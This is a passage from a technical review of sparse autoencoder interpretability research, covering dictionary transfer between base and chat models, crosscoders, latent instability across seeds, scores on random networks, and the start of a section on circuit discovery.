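The excluded tokens were mostly the start token and, in Mistral, newlines. They made up about 0.2% of tokens in both chat models, but the base dictionaries reconstructed them very poorly. Including them raised the base dictionary's mean squared error on Mistral's chat version from 1,327 to 724,350. On Qwen, explained variance fell to −160%, which is worse than using the average activation for every token.

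The 2024 researchers also tried the first version of Gemma 2B, where transfer failed even without those tokens. The base dictionary recovered only 25% of the CE loss on the chat version, and the chat dictionary applied to the base version did far worse than deleting the activation. They traced this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, Kutsyk and co-authors repeated the test on models fine-tuned for a task. They applied one existing base SAE to a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems and another to a Gemma 2B trained first for chat and then on Python code. Both tests used the text the SAEs were originally trained on.

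| | Mistral base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma base | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Rise in CE loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |

Kutsyk and co-authors also checked individual latents, which few such tests do. For about 1,000 latents in each dictionary, they computed the correlation between a latent's activations in the base and fine-tuned versions of the model over the same tokens. The average was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, though about 10% of Gemma's latents had a correlation above 0.8. Some latents may therefore still work in the fine-tuned model when the rest of the dictionary is useless there, but they warn that this could be noise. They never ran the fine-tuned models on mathematics or code, the kinds of text people would use them for.

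Transfer also seems to get worse in a network's last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base SAEs did almost exactly as well as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model at every layer tested except the deepest.

### Replies that the chat model wrote

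A small part of the 2024 experiment tested the dictionaries on model-generated text. The researchers took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, generated the chat model's replies with greedy decoding, and scored the same Pile-fitted dictionaries separately on the prompts and the replies. The table shows explained variance, again excluding tokens whose activation vectors are extremely long.

| Chat model | Text | Chat model's dictionary | Base model's dictionary |
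|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | The Pile | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Prompts | 62.6% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Its own replies | 54.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | The Pile | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Prompts | 67.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Its own replies | 66.6% | 57.0% |

The third column changes only the text, keeping the dictionary and model the same. Scores were 15 points lower on the model's own replies than on web text for Mistral, and almost 10 points lower for Qwen. These dictionaries were fitted on real text and tested on samples, the reverse of the usual worry, but the drop shows that a chat model's activations on the two kinds of text can differ enough to matter.

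Generation may not be the main cause of the drop in explained variance. Explained variance also fell on the prompts, which the models did not write, and on Qwen it fell as much there as on the replies. Instructions in chat format are unlike most web text, whoever writes them. The test was also very small, and greedy replies are the model's most predictable text. Mistral's loss on its own replies was only 0.16. Substituting the chat dictionary's reconstruction nearly tripled it to 0.46, yet CE loss recovered was still 97.7%.

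### Repairing a dictionary cheaply

The same researchers fixed the outlier problem by fine-tuning the base SAE on the chat model's activations. For Mistral, they used 5 million tokens of the Pile, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. With every token included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% for the SAE trained from scratch, and the fine-tuned SAE used fewer latents per token. For Qwen, fine-tuning on 2.5 million activations raised explained variance from −160% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for an SAE trained from scratch.

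They tested this repair only on the Pile and did not check whether the repaired latents were as easy to interpret. They suggested continuing training on the chat model's own generations, which Gemma Scope 2 later did on a large scale.

Filling the gaps in a dictionary fitted on a model's own samples is probably harder than adapting a base model's dictionary to its chat version. When the model changes a little and the text stays the same, most latents need only a small adjustment. But a subject missing from the samples needs a new latent, and five million tokens would contain few examples of anything rare.

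### Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the model

Galichin and colleagues measured the two changes one after the other. They fitted TopK SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They scored the SAEs by the fraction of variance left unexplained.

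When the base model read conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of web text, unexplained variance rose by about 5%, apparently in percentage points. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3%. The change of text therefore raised unexplained variance about twice as much as the change of weights, which fits the refusal-direction experiment, where chat data mattered more than the chat model. SAEs fitted directly on the chat models with chat data did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on a quarter as many tokens.

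The ratio varies between models. The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing from either change, and Galichin and colleagues suggest that their base versions had already been pretrained on a lot of conversation. With the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B in the 2024 experiment, changing the model caused the larger loss instead. The base dictionary lost 15 points when the chat model replaced the base model on the Pile and 2 more when the text changed to the chat model's replies.

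The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many models, so the 5% figure measures the effect of changing the text in general. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison with text that the base model generated.

### Feature drift

Galichin and colleagues propose feature drift to explain why a base model's dictionary can work on its chat version. In their view, fine-tuning mostly recombines features that the base model already has, so the dictionary's directions stay useful while the contexts that activate them change. They consider the similarity between the two models' activations only part of the explanation.

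To test this, they ran base and chat models on the same web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This was 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On those tokens they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|x_{\text{chat}} - \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|},$$

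where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of latents active on the token in each model. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7. They take values below 1 as a sign that the base SAE captures something specific to the chat model. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, an IR of 0.5 means that 67 are the same, and an IR of 0.1 means that 18 are.

The ER result is weaker than it looks because the tokens were selected for having a cosine similarity below 0.9 between their base and chat activations. For these tokens, the squared distance between the two activations must be more than $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ of the squared length of $x_{\text{chat}}$. A dictionary that leaves a tenth of that squared length unexplained would therefore have an ER of at most $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.53$, whatever fine-tuning had done. An ER below 1 mostly shows that the SAE reconstructs those tokens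 reasonably well.

The low overlap has two possible causes. The chat model may be using the base model's features in new contexts, as Galichin and colleagues argue. Or it may have a feature that the dictionary lacks and approximates with its closest directions. Either would change the set of active latents and leave reconstruction mostly intact.

Latents also changed much more than raw activations in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026), which fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with those from before fine-tuning. For the latent activations of an unchanged Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, the similarity fell as low as 0.557 at layer 22 of 26 but stayed at or above 0.874 at layer 7.

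Activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 may still differ substantially. Suppose that a constant vector, the same for every token, accounts for 90% of each activation's squared length. Two activations would then have a similarity of 0.9 even if their varying parts were unrelated, and a similarity of 0.96 would mean that the varying parts have a similarity of only 0.6. An SAE subtracts a constant before it computes its latents, so its latents depend mainly on the varying parts. This could explain much of the gap in Chopra's results even if no particular features were rewritten.

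The strongest evidence for feature drift is a causal test on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed the chat model's refusal direction, then chose the 64 latents from the base SAE that were most strongly associated with harmful requests in the chat model. They did the same with the base model's activations, and only 5 of the 64 latents were the same. The best weighted sum of the latents chosen from the chat model accounted for 26% of the refusal direction's squared length, compared with 12% for those chosen from the base model. (For 64 random directions, the figure would be about 3%.)

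The sum of dictionary directions chosen from the chat model's activations suppressed refusals about as much as the true direction did. When used to cause refusals, it made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The sum chosen from the base model's activations had little effect in either case. A dictionary fitted without the chat model or any chat text therefore contained directions that control refusal, which is a good result for transfer.

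The weighted sum still leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. Its weights were fitted to that known direction, so someone without it would not have found the same sum. The two models were also compared with different prompt formats. The researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's after a plain line break, so some of the difference between the two sets of latents may come from the format.

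### Crosscoders and latents found only in the chat model

Other researchers look for features that fine-tuning adds. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary fitted on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same token and gives each latent $j$ one activation $f_j$ but two directions:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = b_{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = b_{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

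A crosscoder latent counts as chat-only if its direction for the base model has a length near zero, because it then helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found 3,176 chat-only latents among the 73,728 in an L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but showed that most of them were not specific to the chat model.

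One cause is what they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.5 times the length of the vector the crosscoder outputs, the best output is 0.25 shorter than the true vector, or zero if the true vector is shorter than 0.25. The chat vector shrinks to length 0.75 and the base vector to zero, so the concept appears to be missing from the base model.

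The other cause, latent decoupling, happens because the L1 penalty can be the same for two different descriptions of a concept that both models share. The crosscoder could use one latent with directions of length 1 in both models, which at activation 2 gives a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. It could also use one chat-only and one base-only latent, each with a direction of length 1 and activation 2, which gives $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. The crosscoder may learn the second description, so that one shared concept appears as two model-specific latents.

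To find such cases, Minder and colleagues tested how well a chat-only latent's direction explained the base model's reconstruction and reconstruction error, compared with the chat model's. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on average and does not penalise their lengths. Two latents for one concept therefore use twice as much of that budget as one would. Most of this version's chat-only latents passed the tests, and a larger number passed than in the L1 version. L1 crosscoders for two Llama 3 models produced the same artefacts.

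Many of the remaining latents are easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests or stereotypes, others to false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. To test their effect, Minder and colleagues added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this narrowed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. Adding all the crosscoder's latents closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Over full replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the gap than its latents did.

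### New features or old features in new contexts

If the chat-only latents were new features, they would contradict the claim that fine-tuning recombines existing ones. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active in different contexts. Suppose the base model has one direction for harmful content and another for the end of a question, and chat training makes the model activate both together at the end of a harmful request. A crosscoder could then correctly describe the combined activation with one chat-only latent, and a base SAE could correctly describe it with two old latents.

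Some of the crosscoder results suggest drift. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly identical directions. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the models seem to represent those concepts in the same way but use them differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning with a crosscoder analysis, and also reports that features found only in the base model are suppressed.

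The views conflict on how much a base dictionary misses. If fine-tuning only rearranged existing features, a base dictionary with enough latents should describe the chat model about as well as a chat dictionary does. It does slightly worse, but the 9% gap doesn't show which view is right, because the chat dictionaries were also trained on chat text.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) argues that fine-tuning changes a model's activations in ways the base model's dictionary cannot represent. The study fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to frozen weights, and passed the difference between the adapted and original activations through Gemma Scope SAEs. The reconstruction error was larger than the difference itself at every layer. But those SAEs were trained on whole activations, so there was no reason to expect them to reconstruct differences.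 The study also fitted new SAEs on the differences and found that their directions had an average best match of 0.071 with any Gemma Scope direction. A random direction would match about as well, at roughly 0.067 for 16,384 directions in 3,584 dimensions. The new SAEs may have learned little, so the low match is weak evidence that fine-tuning created new features.

Failing to find new latents is also only weak evidence that none exist. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one narrow behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found latents that controlled the behaviour in five of the ten models at one sparsity setting and in four at another. A variant that reserves part of its dictionary for differences between the model before and after fine-tuning found such latents in all ten.

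The chat template may matter more than this dispute to someone generating the fitting text. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An independent L1 crosscoder for the same models, trained without the template, had only 265 chat-only latents out of 16,384. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary explain the low number. Text that a chat model writes from the start token alone would contain template tokens only if the model happened to write them, so a dictionary fitted on that text would probably miss many of the latents that distinguish the chat model. Replies to properly formatted prompts do contain template tokens.

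Minder and colleagues ran their causal test on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. They repeated it for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, where other models wrote the replies, and saw the same trends. This is one of the few checks of whether a result from a model's own replies holds on text the model did not write. It covers which groups of latents matter most, but not whether each latent has the same function in both kinds of text.

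## Why good reconstruction does not show that the same features were found

If premise (c) fails, FaithfulSAE's good reconstruction scores on real text don't show that its dictionaries found the right features. The premise can fail for dictionaries of ordinary size too, because they can fit well with the wrong latents.

### Rotating a dictionary

The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which has no threshold and no sparsity rule. Its decoder is a matrix $W$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. For an activation $h$, the latents are $z = W^\top h$ and the reconstruction is $WW^\top h$. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use this case to separate reconstruction from the meaning of individual latents. Let $Q$ be a matrix that rotates the $k$ latents among themselves, and replace $W$ with $W' = WQ$. Then

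$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

because $QQ^\top$ is a rotation followed by its reverse. Both dictionaries give the same reconstruction of every activation, but the latents of the rotated one are $z' = Q^\top z$.

Suppose legal text adds (1, 0) to a two-dimensional activation and French text adds (0, 1). One dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another has the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees, so its latent A has direction (0.71, 0.71) and its latent B has direction (−0.71, 0.71).

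| Text | Activation | Law latent | French latent | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| French | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Legal and French | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four activations perfectly. A threshold of 0.5 on the law latent correctly classifies all four as legal or non-legal text, but no threshold on latent A or latent B alone gets more than three right. A researcher who looked up the texts on which latent A is highest would find French legal documents and might label it that way.

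The law latent can still be recovered, since it equals 0.71 times latent A minus 0.71 times latent B. In general, a linear classifier that uses all the latents can do equally well after the dictionary rotates, because its weights can rotate too. FaithfulSAE's classification tests could not have detected a rotation either, because they used reconstructed activations.

### What sparsity adds

Sparsity rules penalize some rotations more than others. An SAE sets negative latents to zero, so the rotated dictionary would need a third latent, with direction (0.71, −0.71), to reconstruct legal text. If the four kinds of text are equally common, it would then average 1.25 active latents per token, compared with 1 for the dictionary with law and French latents, and its L1 penalty would be about 6% higher. Training should therefore lead to the law and French latents, if it finds them.

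*Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritize consistent features, gives a guarantee for TopK SAEs. Any two trained on the same data learn the same dictionary, up to the order and scale of the latents, if they have minimal reconstruction error, the data covers enough combinations of features, and no two different combinations of $k$ latents give the same output.

The requirement that combinations be distinct fails when several features share a few dimensions. Take three features in a plane with directions $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.5, 0.87)$ and $c = (-0.5, 0.87)$. Since $a + c = b$, a token that contains both $a$ and $c$ has the same activation as a token that contains only $b$. A sparse dictionary would describe both tokens with the latent for $b$, since this takes one latent instead of two, and would therefore be wrong about the first token.

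*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tests a case like this with artificial activations. The researchers built 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them confined to a single plane, and made each activation the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs with several random seeds. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly on nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features less well.

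The theorem's other conditions are also hard to meet with real models. Dictionaries usually leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained, so several quite different dictionaries can come equally close to the best achievable loss. Of the conditions, model-sampled text would be most likely to break the one on data coverage, because samples leave out subjects and repeat the same combinations of formatting and phrasing.

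### Models retrained on their own output

Gupte and colleagues used the rotation argument to explain what happened to SAEs when they repeatedly retrained two models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, on their own output. In each of five generations, the current model generated about 5.1 million tokens, and they trained it on that text to get the next model. Every sample began from the start token alone, at temperature 1 and without truncation. As a control, they trained a copy of each model for the same number of steps on a fresh slice of the Pile in each generation.

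The models became worse at predicting real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so higher is worse. On held-out text from the Pile, the fifth-generation Pythia had 2.13 times the perplexity of its control and the fifth-generation Gemma had 1.46 times, or gaps of 0.75 and 0.38 nats per token. Gemma's control improved, but Pythia's got worse, from a perplexity of 23.2 to about 30, so some of Pythia's decline came from the continued training itself.

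These figures are weak evidence of how closely the samples resemble real text. No model has a lower expected loss on text sampled at temperature 1 than the model that wrote it. So with unlimited samples, the model would have nothing to learn from its own output, however unlike real text that output was. The decline probably comes from fitting a small set of samples with noisy updates, and from errors that carry over from one generation to the next.

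Gupte and colleagues then evaluated SAEs trained on the original models. For Pythia, they used layer 8, with dictionaries of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 latents and three SAE designs. For Gemma, they used JumpReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents at layers 5, 12 and 19. They tested each SAE unchanged on every generation, then tested a copy after further training on the activations of that generation's model. They report all results as differences from the control model of the same generation.

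On Pythia, the unchanged SAEs got worse with each generation. Their explained variance, squared error and number of active latents moved further from the control's values, most of all for the largest dictionary. On Gemma, there was little change at layer 5, a moderate gap at layer 12, and a large and growing one at layer 19. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly track token-level structure, which differs little between human and generated text, but they did not test this.

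Fine-tuning the SAEs closed nearly all of the reconstruction gap at every layer. To test whether it also restored the individual latents, Gupte and colleagues trained classifiers for 35 tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each task, they trained classifiers on only the one, two or five latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and another on all the latents.

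In Pythia, classifiers that used few latents became less accurate relative to the control with each generation, and those that used a single latent lost the most accuracy. Fine-tuning did not fix this. Classifiers that used all the latents lost almost no accuracy. The dictionary still held the information, but it was spread across more latents, as in the rotated example.

Other results were mixed. In Gemma, the clearest loss for small sets of latents was at layer 12, and fine-tuning repaired much of it. Gupte and colleagues also ran two tests in which they removed latents. In the first, they trained a classifier for professions on data in which every professor was male and every nurse female, then removed the latents most closely tied to gender to see whether the classifier improved on balanced data. Pythia's SAEs did worse than the control's for most numbers of removed latents, and fine-tuning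 did not consistently help. In the second, they removed the latents for one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. The results were near zero or changed sign.

Unlike fitting a dictionary on samples, this experiment changed the model's weights. Gupte and colleagues evaluated the SAEs on real text, using OpenWebText for reconstruction and labelled public datasets for the classifiers, but they do not specify which text produced the activations for fine-tuning the SAEs. The results therefore can't show what happens when the model stays fixed and only the fitting text changes. They do show that, in a real language model, an SAE can recover its reconstruction score without recovering the usefulness of its individual latents.

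A rotation may not be the cause in Pythia. The retrained model itself may now represent professions or news topics less distinctly, which any dictionary would reflect. Gupte and colleagues say their argument predicts only that feature-level damage is possible. They also ran each five-generation sequence only once, so their error bars cover repeated fine-tuning of the SAE but not repeated training of the model. This matters because the result appeared in one small model and not clearly in the larger one.

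### The same text with a different seed

If training reliably picked one basis, two SAEs trained on the same activations would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the random starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%. An earlier post by EleutherAI, the research group where they work, gave 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia setup and matching rule, so the exact percentage isn't very reliable.

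Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no partner in the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest available partner in another SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short fragments of longer words, often in other languages. Someone who had trained only the second SAE could have concluded that the model has no feature for country names in case citations.

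Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima. They conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. This is a problem for premise (c) even without generated text. Both SAEs minimise the same loss on the same real text, so we can't tell from a low loss which one has the right latents.

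Gerasimov and colleagues studied the disagreement using 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each trained on a billion tokens of FineWeb. For each of the 16,384 latents in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

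The unstable latents mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them hardly changed the explained variance or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on a dictionary's main latents, but it also means that a score averaged over tokens barely depends on whether the unstable ones are right.

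Gerasimov and colleagues also found signs of the rotation problem. The unstable latents in one SAE spanned nearly the same space as those in another, although their individual directions differed. However, that space had an effective dimension of around 60% of the full activation space, whereas the plane in their artificial example had 2 of 32 dimensions. Two spaces as large as those in the SAEs would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support rotation as one mechanism but do not prove that it produces every unstable latent.

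Their comparison of SAE designs is the most directly relevant to reconstruction scores. The table shows four designs with the same layer, the same dictionary size and about 60 active latents per token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
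| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The designs that reconstruct better are less repeatable, so choosing among them by explained variance would select the one whose latents depend most on the random seed. Similarly, raising $K$ in the TopK SAE from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.862 to 0.902 but more than doubled the unstable share, from 5.3% to 11.8%.

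### Methods that claim more stable dictionaries

Several groups think the instability is a fault of current training methods and can be fixed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. They note that stability and good reconstruction can coexist in their construction, but that this does not show one training run can achieve both.

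Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, add no extra runs. They noticed that a latent's encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ often have little to do with each other, so that the latent detects one thing and writes another. In the simplest case, where a single latent has to reconstruct a single activation $x$ perfectly, we need $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$. Then $x$ is some multiple $\alpha d$ of the decoder direction, and substituting gives

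$$\alpha d = \alpha\,(e \cdot d)\,d,$$

so $e \cdot d = 1$. They therefore build this condition into the SAE for every latent. In ordinary SAEs the product clusters around two values, and latents where it is close to zero tend to be uninterpretable.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, their SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than standard ones and had almost no dead latents. On Gemma, with 65,000 latents, dictionaries trained from two seeds also agreed more closely. This is encouraging, but the constraint removes only one kind of freedom. In the law and French example, the original and rotated dictionaries both satisfy $e \cdot d = 1$ for every latent, so the constraint rules out neither.

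*iSAE*, which *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses as a baseline, adds a loss term that discourages different sparse combinations of latents from producing nearly the same output, as $a + c$ and $b$ did in the plane. This moves the dictionary toward the condition that the theorem in *Position* requires. But if the model's features do share a plane, a dictionary that satisfies the condition can't be the true one.

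Some reported gains in stability may come from how it was tested. Another baseline in *Beyond SAEs*, the Archetypal SAE, groups the activations into clusters and learns latents from the cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung say its stability came from giving every run the same initial clusters. The matching rule also affects the result, so it helps that *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures of agreement, including the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose.

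More agreement between seeds is good evidence that latents are correct, but it isn't proof. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained two SAEs on artificial data with known features. A latent's similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE had a correlation of 0.625 with its similarity to a true feature. One group of latents agreed closely across the two SAEs but matched no true feature. Something in the data or the training method must have pushed both runs to the same mistake. Gaps in the fitting text could do this, and text sampled from one model would have the same gaps in every run.

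### Good scores on untrained networks

A more basic problem for premise (c) is that SAEs can score well when there are no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average size and spread as the trained weights. Others kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and others were the models before training.

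Heap and colleagues scored the latents with automated interpretability. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads examples of text on which a latent is active, writes an explanation, and then uses it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activate the latent. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Explained variance and the similarity between activations and reconstructions were also close. As a control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

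The control suggests that the scores come from structure in the input text. A random network gives the same token the same vector each time and preserves much of the text's sparse structure. An SAE can learn latents for particular tokens from that structure, and a language model can easily explain such latents. Heap and colleagues showed with toy models that random networks can preserve or strengthen this structure, but they did not establish which effect explains their results.

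Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones most kept responding to one or a few. CE loss recovered makes sense only for the trained model, since a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction. They claim that high average scores don't prove that SAEs have found real features, not that SAEs fail to find them in trained models.

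The two cases differed even more in agreement across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, although explanations of the latents could still score highly.

Randomising the SAE instead of the model gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were limited to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on classification using a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour through the latents.

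These results help explain how a dictionary fitted on samples could score well on real text without having found the same features. Latents for common tokens and phrases would probably carry over and could account for much of the score. We would need a test that separates the more abstract latents from these token-level ones to learn whether the abstract ones also carry over.

### Latents that work on one dataset but not another

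Even when a dictionary contains a good latent for a concept, a researcher can pick the wrong one by searching on the wrong text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested this with answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information given. The researchers used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. They searched for latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a public dataset of passages with questions, then tested the best ones on four other datasets.

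On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations. On the other datasets the results varied widely:

- On equations that either defined every variable or left one undefined, several latents did well, as did the linear classifier.
- On IDK, a set of questions in the style of SQuAD, only a few of the top latents matched the linear classifier.
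- On questions about the ages of real actors and of people with invented names, a few latents did well and the linear classifier did badly.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

These results are for layer 31. At layer 20, performance was generally worse, and nearly all the top SQuAD latents failed on the questions about actors. The researchers then searched for latents on each dataset separately. They found latents with accuracies above 80% for every dataset, including some at layer 20 for the datasets on which the SQuAD latents had failed. So the dictionary contained useful latents for those kinds of question, but the search on SQuAD had not found them.

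Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference, so the failures had more to do with the kind of question than with small changes in format. The linear classifier's accuracy on other datasets also varied a lot with the SQuAD examples it was trained on, so SAEs are not uniquely bad at generalizing across datasets. Part of the difficulty may be that the model treats answerability as several different things.

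The researchers suspect that feature splitting is part of the cause, along with a training objective that does not reward general latents. A dictionary might have separate latents for a missing date in a passage, an undefined variable and an unfamiliar name, but none for answerability in general. They also kept their search for latents deliberately simple, and a better one might have found more general latents.

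A reconstruction score would not reveal this failure, because the dictionary was the same throughout and contained the useful latents. Searching for a latent on a model's own samples carries a similar risk. If those samples contain only one kind of unanswerable question, the search could return a latent for that kind alone, which might not activate on the questions people actually ask.

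## Whether circuits found on synthetic prompts hold on natural text

Premise (d) is that circuits found on a model's samples also operate on real text. A circuit depends on its prompts more directly than a dictionary depends on its corpus, because the prompts are the method's only definition of the task. Most circuit studies use prompts that researchers wrote from templates, and the evidence from them is mixed. Circuits for copying repeated tokens and for matching verbs to their subjects still mattered on web and encyclopedia text, but in one model a small change of wording changed nearly every connection in the circuit.

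### How researchers find a circuit

The usual method starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use subject-verb agreement as an example. The clean prompt, "The book on the table", calls for a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", calls for a plural one. The researcher also needs a number $m(x)$ for what the model does on prompt $x$, such as the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. The behaviour to explain is the change in this number between the two prompts:

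$$B = m(x_{\text{clean}}) - m(x_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

Next, the researcher scores every edge, meaning every connection that carries the output of one component (such as an attention head) to a later one. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt, then records how much $m$ changes. This tests the edge's causal effect directly, but it takes a separate run for each edge. Attribution patching estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each edge's activation between the two prompts by the slope of $m$ with respect to that activation.

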